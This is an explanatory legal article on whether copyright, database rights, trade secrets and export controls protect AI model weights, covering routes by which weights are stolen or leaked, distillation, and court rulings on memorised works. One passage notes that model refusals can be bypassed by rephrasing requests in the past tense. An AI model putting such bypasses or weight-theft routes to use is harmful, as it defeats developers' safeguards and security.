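# Legal protection of AI model weights: copyright, database rights, trade secrets and export controls, and what they mean for security and open release

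## What model weights are and how they leave a developer's control

Model weights are the numbers that a neural network acquires in training. A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer, through a long series of multiplications and additions. The weights are the values it multiplies by. The law firm Gibson Dunn's guide to American export rules, *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access*, similarly defines weights as the numerical parameters that determine a model's internal logic and result from its design and training. Anyone who has a copy of the weights and the code that sets the order of the calculations can run the model.

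Copyright, the European database right, trade secret law and export controls might protect a file of model weights. Which ones help a developer, and against whom, depends on what weights are and how the copy left the developer's control.

### How training produces the numbers

A model with a single weight, *w*, might predict an answer by multiplying its input by *w*. Suppose its training data contain one example, in which the input is 2 and the right answer is 6. The developer starts with an arbitrary value, say *w* = 1, so the model's first prediction is 2, which is 4 too low. A training algorithm then repeatedly adjusts *w* in the direction that reduces the squared error. With a step size of 0.1, the weight moves to 2.6, then to 2.92, and so on towards 3. People chose the form of the calculation, the example, the measure of error and the step size, but the algorithm calculated the trained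 value of *w*.

Large models are trained the same way, with billions or trillions of weights. *Intellectual Property Protection for Deep Learning Model and Dataset Intelligence* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes training as a search for the set of weights θ that minimizes the average error over all the training examples. In a language model, each example is a stretch of text, and the right answer is the next word or piece of a word.

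Later stages of training change the same numbers again. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the successor as a "post-trained version" of K3, meaning that the company trained the older model further. A weights file therefore records the numbers as they stood at one point in training. Someone else who obtains the file can continue the training and end up with a file in which many of the numbers differ from the original's.

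### What weights are not

The architecture is the plan of the network, including how many layers it has, how they connect and which calculation each performs. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the page that accompanies the download, lists 93 layers and 896 "experts" (sub-networks), of which 16 handle any given piece of a word. The whole list fits on half a page. This makes an architecture much harder to guard than weights, as the American research organisation RAND pointed out in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). An engineer can memorise it, many colleagues need to know it, and an attacker who has the weights may be able to infer it from the way they fit together.

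Programmers write a model's architecture in source code, but a model is only partly comparable to ordinary software. The US Copyright Office explains in a 2025 study, summarised in PPC Land's *US Copyright Office releases major AI training report amid intensifying copyright debate*, that code defines a network's basic structure while the weights reflect patterns learned from the training data. In older software, the value lay in the code. According to The Leaflet's *The Heart of AI is Not the Code; It is the Weights*, the code of a large language model is often unremarkable, and the weights represent the largest single capital investment.

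Legal writers disagree about whether weights resemble object code, the machine-readable form into which a compiler translates what a programmer has written. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), an article on free-speech limits to AI regulation, likens the two because weights instruct a machine and convey nothing to a human reader. Henderson and Lemley's *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) rejects the comparison because object code is translated from something a person wrote, whereas weights have no human-written original. Weights are as unreadable as object code but are produced differently, so the disagreement is about which of these facts should count in law.

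Training data are the text, images and other material from which the model learns. Developers scrape much of this material from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers, so they seldom control it exclusively. A model can memorise passages, although its weights do not store the material the way an archive does. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) treats successful extraction of a passage as evidence that the weights encode it in some form. Outputs are what the model returns to users, who can receive millions of them without seeing the weights.

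Weights are also easy to confuse with the know-how behind them, such as which training recipes work and which ideas failed. A later RAND report calls this know-how "algorithmic insights" and describes it as harder to protect than weights because it is spread across many people and systems.

### Expensive to make, cheap to copy

The size of a weights file is roughly the number of parameters times the bytes used for each. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and stores each in 4 bits, or half a byte, which gives 1.4 terabytes. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, put the actual download at 1.56 terabytes. Part of the difference comes from scaling factors that the format stores with each block of numbers. At 16 bits per parameter, a common precision for training, the same model would take up about 5.6 terabytes.

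These files are large by household standards, and RAND thought their size would make theft easier to notice or prevent. But 1.56 terabytes fits on one portable hard drive, and a ten-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer it in about twenty minutes. A thief who takes a 16-bit file can later shrink it to a quarter of its size, usually with some loss of quality.

Making the file is expensive. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models from 2023. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts estimates by the research group Epoch AI up to July 2026, in which the most expensive training run costs hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's.

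Even that leaves out most of the cost. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final training runs for released models. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data, basic research and similar work. The pattern was the same at two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, where final runs took about 23% and 12% of the budget. Someone who copies the weights gets the product of all this spending without paying for it, but doesn't get the record of what failed along the way, so a stolen model is a poorer starting point for building the next generation than its cost suggests.

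To use the file, he needs a matching architecture and enough computing power to run it. A model of this size needs data-centre machines; the Kimi K3 page on Dell's model portal lists a server with Nvidia B300 chips as the compatible platform. But companies rent out such hardware, and running a model costs very little compared with training one. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in the memory of rented chips, says that a competitor who has the file can serve the model "at negligible marginal cost". Kimi K3 is a lawful example. When Willison wrote about its release on 27 July 2026, seven providers were already selling access through the marketplace OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's own price.

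### Five routes out

RAND drew on interviews with 32 experts to list 38 ways of attacking a developer to obtain its weights, in nine categories that range from unpatched software to military takeover. A lawyer can use fewer categories, because legal claims depend mainly on how the first person obtained the copy and who has it now. That first person is the obvious target, but a developer or government may also want a remedy against a later recipient, the platform hosting the file, or a foreign state.

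An insider may copy the weights. RAND's list includes bribery, extortion and placing a candidate who applies for a job in order to steal, and its experts broadly agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. The developer knows who the insider is and has a contract with that person. A rival company or foreign state may have paid for the copy, and this later recipient would have money, know where the file came from and have strong reasons to keep its origin secret.

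An outsider may break in by exploiting a flaw that the developer has not yet patched, tricking an employee out of a password, or finding a second copy of the weights on a less secure machine. Some of the tools are cheap. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives its owner full remote control of a device. Other tools belong to intelligence services, and RAND judged eight of the 38 methods likely to be feasible only for the two most capable classes of attacker. These assessments rest on expert opinion and on attacks that became public, and RAND thought they might well understate the threat. Legal action against the thief is difficult because he may be anonymous or may work for a state that will not hand him over. The law can then reach only those who later run the file and the platforms that host it.

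A customer or partner may leak a copy that the developer gave them. Some developers share their weights with very few others. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* reports that OpenAI said in October 2023 that it shared its unreleased weights only with Microsoft, its technology partner. But a popular model has to run in many places at once, and *CloakLM* lists rented chips and shared data centres among the points of exposure. The best-known early leaks, of models by Meta and the French company Mistral, both began with people who had legitimate access.

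The partner is bound by a contract, but strangers who download the file from a forum a week later are not, and they may not know where it came from. *IP Protection in the Era of Visual Generative AI* (2026) describes how people repackage leaked models and pass them on, after which the original holder may no longer have practical control over reuse. Every download also makes a new copy. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* makes this point about authors whose works a model has memorised, but it applies to the developer too. The number of people who have copied the weights keeps growing, and most of them have less and less connection to the original wrongdoing.

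A rival can also imitate a model by sending it many questions and training another model on the answers, a practice called distillation. Denain and Wu report that Anthropic accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with its Claude models in this way. In distillation, the weights file never leaves the developer's control. The developer's dispute is with a customer who may have broken the terms of service, and then with anyone who uses the imitation, which has different weights.

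Finally, the developer may publish the weights. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, whereas users of a closed-weight model can reach it only through a service, usually a paid one (Leung, *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3*). Moonshot AI released K3's weights on Hugging Face, the main public platform for sharing models, and released those of K3.1 Pro there in early November (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). Once weights are public, RAND observes, securing particular copies no longer has any value.

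Developers who publish weights usually attach a licence, so they don't give everything away. Moonshot's licence for K3 requires a company that sells access to models, and whose group has revenue above $20 million over twelve months, to sign a separate agreement before using K3 commercially. Developers can still lose control without any theft, because licensees may ignore the conditions and people who later get the weights from them may never read them. Whether such terms bind anyone depends partly on copyright, since the usual open-source licences are essentially copyright licences, and *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) finds no settled precedent on whether copyright covers weights.

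### Four regimes and four questions

Copyright gives the author of an original work, such as a novel or a computer program, the exclusive right to copy and distribute it. The EU's separate database right lets those who invest substantially in obtaining, verifying or presenting a database's contents stop others from extracting or reusing a substantial part of them. Trade secret law protects information that is valuable because it is not generally known and that its holder takes reasonable measures to keep secret. The holder can bring a misappropriation claim against anyone who acquires, uses or discloses the information by improper means or in breach of a duty. Export control law requires a government licence to send listed goods, software or technology abroad or share them with foreign persons. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025)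 first added the weights of certain advanced closed models to the US Commerce Department's list, and the department removed them in November 2026.

Patents are a major form of intellectual property, but they are not on this list because they play only a small role in protecting weights. A patent protects an invention, such as a machine or a method, and a file of learned numbers is hard to present as one. A developer can try to patent an architecture or a training technique. But someone who copies the finished weights does not carry out the training, so a patent on the technique may not cover the copying, and the application would publish details that the developer would rather keep secret. Patent offices also commonly take years to examine an application, and by then the model is likely to be obsolete. A patent on a method of *running* models could still be enforced against a thief who runs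 the stolen weights that way.

The usefulness of each of the four regimes depends partly on what it covers, which may be the file itself, the investment behind it, its secrecy, or its transfer across a border. A developer whose model has been imitated needs different protection from one whose employee left with the weights on a hard drive.

Once the file is on a public forum, a legal rule that binds only the person who broke a promise is of little use, but one that binds everyone may catch people who downloaded the file in good faith.

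A developer's weights can reach another continent in an afternoon, so it matters which remedy a law provides and how quickly. The remedy could be damages, a court order, a prison sentence or the removal of a file from a website.

And does the protection survive publication, whether the developer chose to publish or a leaker did it for them?

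## Whether a developer owns copyright in the weights

Copyright would be useful to a developer if it covered weights, because it applies to people who never signed a contract and continues after publication. But it protects works that have an author, and a training algorithm calculates the numbers in a weights file. No American court has squarely decided whether that rules weights out, and neither has the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose reading of EU law binds the courts of the member states. Most of the lawyers cited below think weights are probably unprotected in both the US and the EU. The answer might be different in Britain, where the law has an unusual provision on works without a human author.

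### Human authorship

The leading American case, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, concerns an image called "A Recent Entrance to Paradise", in which the computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register copyright. According to Sterne Kessler's *Cert Denied, But One Thing Is Cert-ain*, he described it as "Created autonomously by machine", named his AI system as the sole author and listed himself only as the owner. The Copyright Office refused the application, and the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the refusal in March 2025. The court reasoned from the Copyright Act as a whole, in which Congress tied the length of copyright to the author's life, let heirs inherit it and required a signature to transfer it, none of which makes sense for a machine.

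The Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal on 2 March 2026 and gave no reasons (Bomboy, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*, 2026). The federal government had urged it to decline (IPWatchdog, *Supreme Court Denies Thaler’s Latest Attempt to Register Copyright to AI-Generated Image*, 2026). A refusal to hear a case sets no precedent, and Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Denies Review in AI Authorship Case* accurately describes the 2025 opinion as standing but not addressed by the Supreme Court. Knobbe Martens' *Thaler v. Perlmutter* goes too far in saying that the refusal "essentially applies this principle nationwide", because a court in California could still disagree with the opinion. That possibility makes little difference to anyone who wants to register a work, because the Copyright Office applies the same rule to every application.

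*Thaler* doesn't settle the question for weights, because Thaler disclaimed any human contribution and, as Knobbe Martens notes, waived the argument that he was the author himself. The ruling also leaves open how much human involvement copyright requires. An AI company would make the argument that Thaler gave up, naming the engineers who designed the training run as the authors and claiming ownership as their employer.

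In its 2023 guidance, the Copyright Office asks whether a person had "creative control" over a work and "actually formed" its expressive elements. Its example is a user who asks a chatbot for a poem about copyright in the style of Shakespeare. The user can expect something that sounds like Shakespeare, but the machine picks the rhymes and the words in each line, so the user is not the poem's author. The Office likens the prompt to instructions given to a commissioned artist.

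Henderson and Lemley, in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, think training fits this comparison. A developer who wants a model to reflect a political outlook gathers texts that express it and trains the model until its answers lean that way. The developer gets roughly the behaviour it wanted, but nobody chose the value of any particular weight. They think this leaves people at least as far from the result as a user who writes a prompt. They conclude only that weights are "likely to be unprotectable in most cases". The D.C. Circuit's ruling has strengthened their premise since the article appeared in December 2024.

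A developer's best reply may be a comparison with photography. In 1884 the Supreme Court upheld copyright in a portrait of Oscar Wilde, although a camera had formed the image, because the photographer had posed Wilde and arranged the costume and the light. An author also doesn't have to foresee every detail. In 1951 a federal appeals court in New York remarked that someone who made an accidental variation when startled by thunder could adopt it as his own. A developer seems to adopt a result in a similar way when it trains several versions of a model, tests them and keeps the best.

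But the photographer's choices are visible in the photograph, and it is hard to find an engineer's idea expressed in a list of numbers. In a January 2025 report, the Copyright Office also rejected the adoption argument for AI-generated works, reasoning that picking among results one did not control is not authorship. A developer could still try the argument, because courts do not have to defer to such guidance, as lawyers at Sidley Austin point out in Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026 Comparisons* (2026). The same lawyers think weights are unlikely to qualify for copyright.

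### Function, and the comparison with object code

Under section 102(b) of the Copyright Act, even a human author gets no copyright in an "idea, procedure, process, system, [or] method of operation". Copyright in a cookery writer's description of a dish, for example, does not stop anyone from cooking it. When courts apply this rule to software, they exclude from protection the elements that a program needs in order to work. Henderson and Lemley argue that weights are functional in this sense because they are in effect the procedure by which the model turns inputs into outputs.

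They also acknowledge that in most of the software cases, the defendant had copied one functional part, such as an interface, and written the rest itself. Someone who takes a weights file copies all of it, and courts treat wholesale copying of a program as infringement. In *Apple v. Franklin* (1983), a maker of Apple-compatible computers had copied Apple's operating-system programs as object code. It argued that copyright could not protect code that people cannot read, or programs that merely operate a machine. A federal appeals court rejected both arguments. A court would therefore need a better reason to refuse protection to weights than that they are unreadable and run a machine.

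The definition of a computer program that Congress added in 1980 also helps the developer. It covers a set of instructions used in a computer to bring about a certain result, and weights arguably fit. But a program must still be an original work of authorship. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* notes that the amended Act never expressly classifies even ordinary programs as literary works, although the legislative history shows that Congress meant to treat them that way.

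Henderson and Lemley distinguish weights from object code because weights have no human-written original, while copyright in object code protects the programmer's own text in another form. A developer might answer that training is a kind of compilation, with the training script and the data as the source. Engineers sometimes call trained models "software 2.0" for this reason, and a second run with the same script, data, random starting values and hardware could even produce the same numbers. But an expert can match stretches of object code to the source statements that produced them, and can't match weights to a training script in this way. The same script run on different data gives entirely different numbers. Someone who copies the weights has therefore not copied the script, and other people usually wrote the data. This seems the most convincing reason to treat weights differently from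 object code, though no court has tested it.

Under the merger doctrine, copyright does not protect expression if an idea can be expressed in only one or a few ways. The doctrine should not bar copyright in model weights, because an enormous number of different files would do the same job. Swapping two units in the same layer of a network, together with their connections, moves many numbers in the file but leaves every output the same. Training from different random starting values also produces different files of about equal quality. But engineers do not choose among these files for expressive reasons, so the existence of alternatives does not show that the weights have an author.

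### Weights as a compilation

Copyright can cover a collection of unprotected items if someone selected or arranged them creatively. In *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991), the US Supreme Court held that an alphabetical telephone directory did not qualify, because compiling it took work but no creativity. A developer therefore cannot claim copyright in model weights on the basis of what training cost. The developer would have to show creative selection or arrangement, but the training algorithm sets the numbers in a weights file and the architecture fixes their order.

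A developer might instead claim the training dataset as its compilation and argue that the weights derive from it. Henderson and Lemley doubt both claims. Many developers start with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and filter it automatically. Scraping everything available is not a creative selection, and any copyright would cover only deliberate, individual filtering decisions. The weights would also have to be substantially similar to the protected selection, which is hard to show because documents may vary in their influence on the model from strong to none.

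A developer that succeeded would get only a "thin" copyright, which covers the creative selection or arrangement but not the individual items. A defendant infringes a thin copyright only by copying very closely. A thief who took the file and trained it further, changing many of the numbers, would have an obvious defence.

### How far human choices carry the claim

Suppose a company builds a model with 7 billion weights to draft legal letters. Its lawyers write 20,000 sample letters. Its engineers add 5 million web documents picked by an automated filter, choose the number of layers and the learning rate (the step size in training), and train the model. Afterwards, an engineer changes 1,000 weights by hand so that the model stops citing a repealed statute.

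The company owns copyright in the letters, but someone who takes the weights copies the letters only if the model has memorised them. The company could make the model memorise the letters and then claim that the weights file is a compressed copy of the company's works. Henderson and Lemley doubt that any developer would use this strategy, because authors who sue AI companies make the same argument.

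The choice of web documents for training adds little to a company's claim to own copyright in the weights, because a filter made that choice. If people had picked the documents one by one, the company might own a thin copyright in the collection, but someone who steals the weights hasn't taken the collection. The number of layers and the learning rate are settings of a method, and copyright doesn't protect methods. The company can own copyright in the text of the configuration file that records these settings, but the thief can write a new file that uses the same ones.

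The hand edits look more like authorship, but they change only one weight in 7 million. Henderson and Lemley note that such editing techniques affect only some of a model's behaviour. In some of these techniques, a person states the correction and another program computes the new values. Even if the engineer typed every value herself, copyright would cover at most her edits. The Copyright Office took that approach in 2023 with *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book with AI-generated pictures, accepting copyright in the book's arrangement but refusing it for the individual pictures.

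More control over the weights would not necessarily strengthen a developer's copyright claim. In the one-weight model described earlier, which must turn 2 into 6, an engineer could skip training and type *w* = 3. A person would then have chosen the number, but only because it is the right answer. The more exactly someone sets a weight to do a job, the more the job determines its value. A developer would need to make choices that are both human and expressive, and there are few opportunities to do so in commercial training.

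### The European Union

EU law protects a work if it is "the author's own intellectual creation", meaning it reflects a person's free and creative choices. In *Football Dataco* (C-604/10), the CJEU held that labour, skill or investment alone is not enough for copyright in a database, as in *Feist*.

Technical function can also rule out copyright protection. In *BSA* (C-393/09), a Czech case about graphical user interfaces, the CJEU held that a component is not original if its technical function dictates its expression. *Are AI models’ weights protected databases?*, a post on the copyright blog of the legal publisher Wolters Kluwer, applies this to weights, arguing that each one is a simple instruction that can only take the form of a number. The post calls this the hardest obstacle to protection. It suggests that high-level control of the training process might be enough for authorship, though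 it calls this debatable.

Many different weight files can perform the same function, which weakens the argument from *BSA*. But in *Brompton Bicycle* (C-833/18), a 2020 case about a folding bike, the CJEU held that the existence of alternatives is not decisive and that courts must look at what drove the creator's choice. If no person chose among the possible weights, the existence of alternatives doesn't support the developer's claim to copyright.

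Begoña González Otero, summarising her research in Wolters Kluwer's *The Jungle Bird, El Diablo, and the Zombie*, considers whether copyright protects a model as a computer program or as another kind of work. She thinks that most models, treated as computer programs, fall outside copyright because nobody can validly claim authorship. Where somebody can, copyright protects only the specific arrangement and leaves the functionality, the most valuable part, free for anyone to use. Treated as another kind of work, a model might be original because of choices about its optimisation procedure, by analogy with the CJEU's ruling on programming languages in *SAS Institute* (C-406/10). But a model also learns beyond its instructions. To decide when it had become creative enough, a court would have to compare the result with earlier works, whereas EU law looks for a person's creative choices.

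The narrow scope would matter less to a developer than González Otero's summary suggests, at least after a theft. A thief who copies the file verbatim takes the specific arrangement as well as the functionality, so the developer's main problem is authorship. González Otero also saw no need for a new right, because developers keep practical control over their models, as OpenAI did by offering GPT-3 only through an online service. That reasoning holds while the weights stay on the developer's machines, but it offers little help after a leak.

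Whether EU copyright law protects model weights was still uncertain in 2026. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026) calls copyright in weights "doubtful" and reports no CJEU authority establishing it.

### The British provision on computer-generated works

British law does not always require a human author. When a computer generates a work that has no human author, section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 treats the person who made "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work" as its author. Copyright in such a work lasts 50 years from the end of the year in which it was made.

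This fits a training run well, because the developer arranges the data, the code and the chips. The Act also counts computer programs, tables and compilations as literary works, and a weights file might be any of these.

A literary work must still be original. British courts now use the European test, which requires a work to be its author's own intellectual creation, as the Court of Appeal confirmed in 2023 in *THJ v Sheridan*. A work with no human author can hardly meet that test. Parliament wrote section 9(3) when British courts accepted skill and labour as enough, and judges have rarely had to apply the section. In 2006 the High Court applied it to the images that a video pool game displayed during play, but a programmer had designed the graphics and written the rules that combined them. Nobody knows whether the section would protect an output that no person designed.

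In December 2024 the British government opened a consultation proposing to repeal section 9(3) unless respondents showed that it was useful. In September 2026 Chambers still described the regime as a difference between British and EU law. A developer who relied on section 9(3) would therefore depend on an untested provision that may be repealed.

Several other countries, including Ireland, New Zealand and India, have similar rules. Under an Indian statute, the author of a computer-generated work is the person who causes it to be created. But The Leaflet, an Indian legal site, says that weights fall outside conventional intellectual property and that contract drafting is the developer's last real protection.

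### The closest court ruling

As of mid-2026, Chambers knew of no American decision that directly established copyright in weights. The closest case is Chinese, and the developer won it on other grounds.

In June 2020 Douyin, TikTok's sister app in China, launched a video effect that turned faces into comic-book characters. Less than two months later a rival app, B612, offered a very similar one. Douyin sued B612's operator, Yiruike, for more than 5 million yuan, according to China IP Law Update's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Releases Typical Cases of Unfair Competition in 2025* (2025). The Beijing Intellectual Property Court compared the models behind the two effects and found that their architecture and the data in their layers were nearly identical. Yiruike had been in a position to copy Douyin's model and did not adequately prove that it had developed its own independently. In March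 2025 the court upheld a ruling that Yiruike had breached Article 2 of the Anti-Unfair Competition Law, a general clause against dishonest business conduct. In September the Supreme People's Court added the case to its list of typical cases, which it publishes to keep lower courts consistent.

The case reported in National Law Review's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* (2025) is weak evidence against copyright in AI models. According to the article's headline, unfair-competition law protects AI models and copyright law does not, but the article gives no reasoning on copyright, and the Supreme People's Court's summary describes only an unfair-competition claim. The case does show that a court can protect the investment in a model without finding an author. This protection is limited because the judges relied on the two apps competing for the same users, and a hobbyist who downloads leaked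 weights is not obviously a competitor.

### What copyright would add

Copyright would give a developer a claim against people with whom it has no contract. As Henderson and Lemley put it, "IP rights operate against the world, but contracts don't." Copyright infringement is subject to strict liability in the United States, so someone who copied leaked weights in good faith would still be liable, although good faith could reduce what they owed. Copyright would survive both a leak and a deliberate release. For a work that employees create, it lasts 95 years from publication or 120 from creation, whichever ends first. Ordinary open-source licences depend on copyright because the licensor enforces them by threatening to withdraw permission to copy.

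The quickest remedy would be a takedown notice. The developer tells a host such as GitHub that a file infringes its copyright, and the host removes the file to keep its immunity. No judge needs to rule first, so a notice can work even if the copyright claim is doubtful. But if the person who posted the file objects, the host must restore it after 10 to 14 business days unless the developer sues, and the developer then has to defend its claim to ownership. Meta sent such notices when its Llama model leaked in 2023 but gave up as copies spread and recipients contested the notices. Hosts may also face less legal risk now. According to Copyhype (2026), a copyright law blog, the Supreme Court's 2026 decision in *Cox v. Sony* significantly changed the rules on when one company is liable for another's infringement, and commentators expect such liability to narrow.

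A court can award statutory damages without proof of loss, but they would probably be tiny next to the cost of training a leaked model. They run from $750 to $30,000 for each work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. The authors' settlement in *Bartz v. Anthropic* reached about $1.5 billion because the case covered hundreds of thousands of books. A developer whose model leaked would probably have only one work, so it could get at most $150,000 from each infringer. It could claim its actual losses and the infringer's profits instead, and ask for an injunction.

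An American developer would also have to apply for registration before it could sue, and the Copyright Office requires applicants to disclose AI-generated material. To get statutory damages, the developer would usually need to have registered the weights before the copying began. As Chambers points out, American copyright doesn't generally reach copying that takes place wholly abroad. Against a foreign thief, the developer would have to rely on the law of a country that protects weights.

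The developer probably owns copyright in the software that runs the model. That gives little protection against someone who steals the weights, because they can run them with other software. Henderson and Lemley describe such programs as relatively simple and deliberately interchangeable.

### Why anti-circumvention law does not fill the gap

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law of 1998, forbids people to break technical measures, such as encryption, that control access to a copyrighted work. It also forbids the sale of tools for doing so. If copyright does not protect weights, breaking the encryption around them does not violate section 1201.

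The developer could encrypt the weights together with its own copyrighted software and argue that the lock protects the software. American appeals courts disagree about whether breaking a lock is illegal when it doesn't threaten copyright infringement, so this argument might succeed in some places. Even then, it would not cover many important cases. An insider who copies the weights with her own credentials breaks no lock. Neither does someone who later downloads the decrypted file, and section 1201 does not prohibit receiving it. Openly released weights have no lock to break.

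Some researchers feared that developers would apply section 1201 to a model's safety training instead. A developer could claim that the model has memorised copyrighted books, that its refusal to recite them is an access control, and that anyone who removes the refusals is circumventing it. Henderson and Lemley think such a claim would fail because refusals hardly control access. Users can get round them by rephrasing a request in the past tense, and ordinary customisation can remove them by accident. The Copyright Office took a similar view in 2024, when it decided that researchers did not need an exemption to bypass guardrails because doing so was not circumvention. A developer who made the claim would also have to admit that its model stores other people's books.

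## When the weights contain other people's copyrighted works

Copyright probably gives a developer little control over its own weights, but it may let other people control them. If a model can reproduce a song or a novel from its training data, the weights file may count as a copy of that work. Anyone who stores, downloads or publishes the file would then need the rightholder's permission or a legal exception. In November 2025, courts in London and Munich reached opposite results on this question within a week of each other. As of August 2026, no American court had decided it.

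### How a work gets into the weights

A language model gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Many words could plausibly follow "The dog barked at the", but within a passage the model has memorised, one continuation is usually far more probable than the rest. The probability of the whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so small differences in them have a large effect. If the model gives each of 50 tokens a probability of 99.9%, it will produce the whole passage about 95% of the time. At 87% per token, it will do so about once in a thousand attempts.

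A model that reproduces text from a book once in a thousand attempts does so far too often for coincidence. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* reports tests on books published after a model was trained, which the model cannot have memorised. The chance of it producing their text was at most about one in ten quadrillion.

Models memorise some books and not others. Mark Lemley, Feder Cooper and colleagues gave Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 70B a snippet from the opening of the first Harry Potter book. The model generated nearly the whole 304-page book, with a 99.2% match to the original, and most of the differences were formatting and American spelling. The same procedure recovered nothing close to the text of Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*, although Meta had trained the model on it too. Models are more likely to memorise passages that occur many times in the training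 data, but nobody can predict exactly which works a model will retain, and a failed extraction doesn't prove that a work is absent from the model.

### Getty Images v. Stability AI

Getty Images, a photo agency, sued Stability AI in London over Stable Diffusion, a model that makes images from text. Getty dropped its claim about training during the trial because it lacked evidence that the training had happened in Britain, but it kept a claim about the weights. British law forbids people to import or distribute an "article" that they know, or have reason to believe, is an infringing copy. Getty argued that the weights were such an article when people in Britain downloaded them.

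On 4 November 2025 the High Court judge Joanna Smith accepted part of this argument. She held that an article can be intangible, so a downloaded file could count as one. But she held that the weights were not an infringing copy, because they did not store any of Getty's photographs. Getty had not tried to prove that anyone could recover particular photographs from the weights. It argued that a model is an infringing copy if its training involved copying, even if the model retains nothing of the photographs.

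The ruling therefore helps publishers of weights less than the outcome suggests. A claimant who had extracted a work from a model would bring different evidence and, under the judge's reading of "article", could sue people who distribute the weights online. In December 2025 she gave Getty permission to appeal on the copyright point. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, which cites sources up to the end of August 2026, still cites her decision and mentions no appeal ruling.

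### The two Munich cases

GEMA, which collects royalties for composers, lyricists and music publishers in Germany, won a case against OpenAI on 11 November 2025 over nine song lyrics that ChatGPT could reproduce. According to CMS's *GEMA vs. OpenAI*, the court held that copyright law forbids both storing the lyrics in a model's parameters and reproducing them in its answers. Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026) reported in August that the judgment was under appeal.

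The same chamber ruled for GEMA again on 31 July 2026, this time against Suno, an American company whose service generates songs. Suno had copied recordings from YouTube and used them for training in the United States. When people working for GEMA typed in a song's original lyrics, title and a style such as "Disco, late 70s", the service returned recognisable versions of the music. It did this for six works, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young".

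Munich Regional Court I (2026) first had to decide whether the songs were in the model. Suno argued that GEMA had provoked the results with thousands of complex prompts. The judges counted only 338 that concerned the six works, from 4 for "Mambo No. 5" to 176 for "Atemlos durch die Nacht", and noted that repeating a prompt doesn't change the model's parameters. The lyrics didn't determine the melody either, since a composer can set the same words to many tunes. The judges concluded that the model had memorised the songs, because the outputs were too long and too similar to the originals to be a coincidence.

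The Munich judges then had to decide whether memorising is copying. EU law lets authors control reproduction "by any means and in any form", and German courts ask whether a physical object fixes the work so that people can perceive it, with technical aids if necessary. The judges compared the weights to an MP3 file, which is a copy even though it discards part of the sound, and to a kind of JPEG that scatters an image's information throughout the file. Suno objected that nobody could point to a distinct, identifiable song in the parameters. It relied on case law including a CJEU ruling that the taste of a spreadable cheese is too subjective for copyright. The judges answered that the cheese ruling concerns what can be a work, and everyone agrees that a song is one.

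EU law has an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of works to find patterns. In both cases the chamber held that the exception doesn't cover copies that remain in the trained model. According to PwC's *LG München*, the chamber reasoned in the OpenAI case that mining doesn't harm authors as long as it extracts only information, but a copy in the model interferes with their ability to exploit the work, and the exception would leave them without payment.

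The court ordered Suno not to store the songs as model parameters in Germany, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. GEMA can enforce that order before the judgment becomes final if it provides €150,000 as security. Suno said that it no longer kept any weights on German servers, but the judges disregarded this statement because it came too late, and added that it was no substitute for a binding promise backed by a penalty. SKW Schwarz's *KI-Flash* (2026) reported on 13 August that the judgment was not yet final.

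The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) concluded that the Munich court had "directly contradicted" the Getty ruling. That seems too strong, because GEMA proved that it could extract the songs from the model and Getty did not attempt to do anything similar. The two Munich rulings also carry less weight than their number suggests, because the same chamber of a trial court made both. It refused both times to refer the question to the CJEU. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the chamber's first judgment mentioned a Hungarian case already pending before the CJEU, C-250/25, which was expected to clarify the law.

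### The American definition of a copy

Section 101 of the US Copyright Act defines copies as material objects in which a work is fixed and from which people can perceive or reproduce it, "either directly or with the aid of a machine or device". A hard drive is a material object and a weights file can stay on it for years, so the dispute is about whether the file contains the novel.

The Copyright Office's 2025 report on AI training said there was a strong argument that copying weights involves the reproduction right if the model has memorised substantial protected expression. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* objects that the Office had no case law to support this view. It also argues that the statute is incoherent, because section 101 counts a work as "fixed" only if the author made or authorised the fixation. Read literally, this means nobody could ever make an infringing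 copy. Courts have ignored this problem, but because of it they can't settle whether weights are copies by reading the definition closely.

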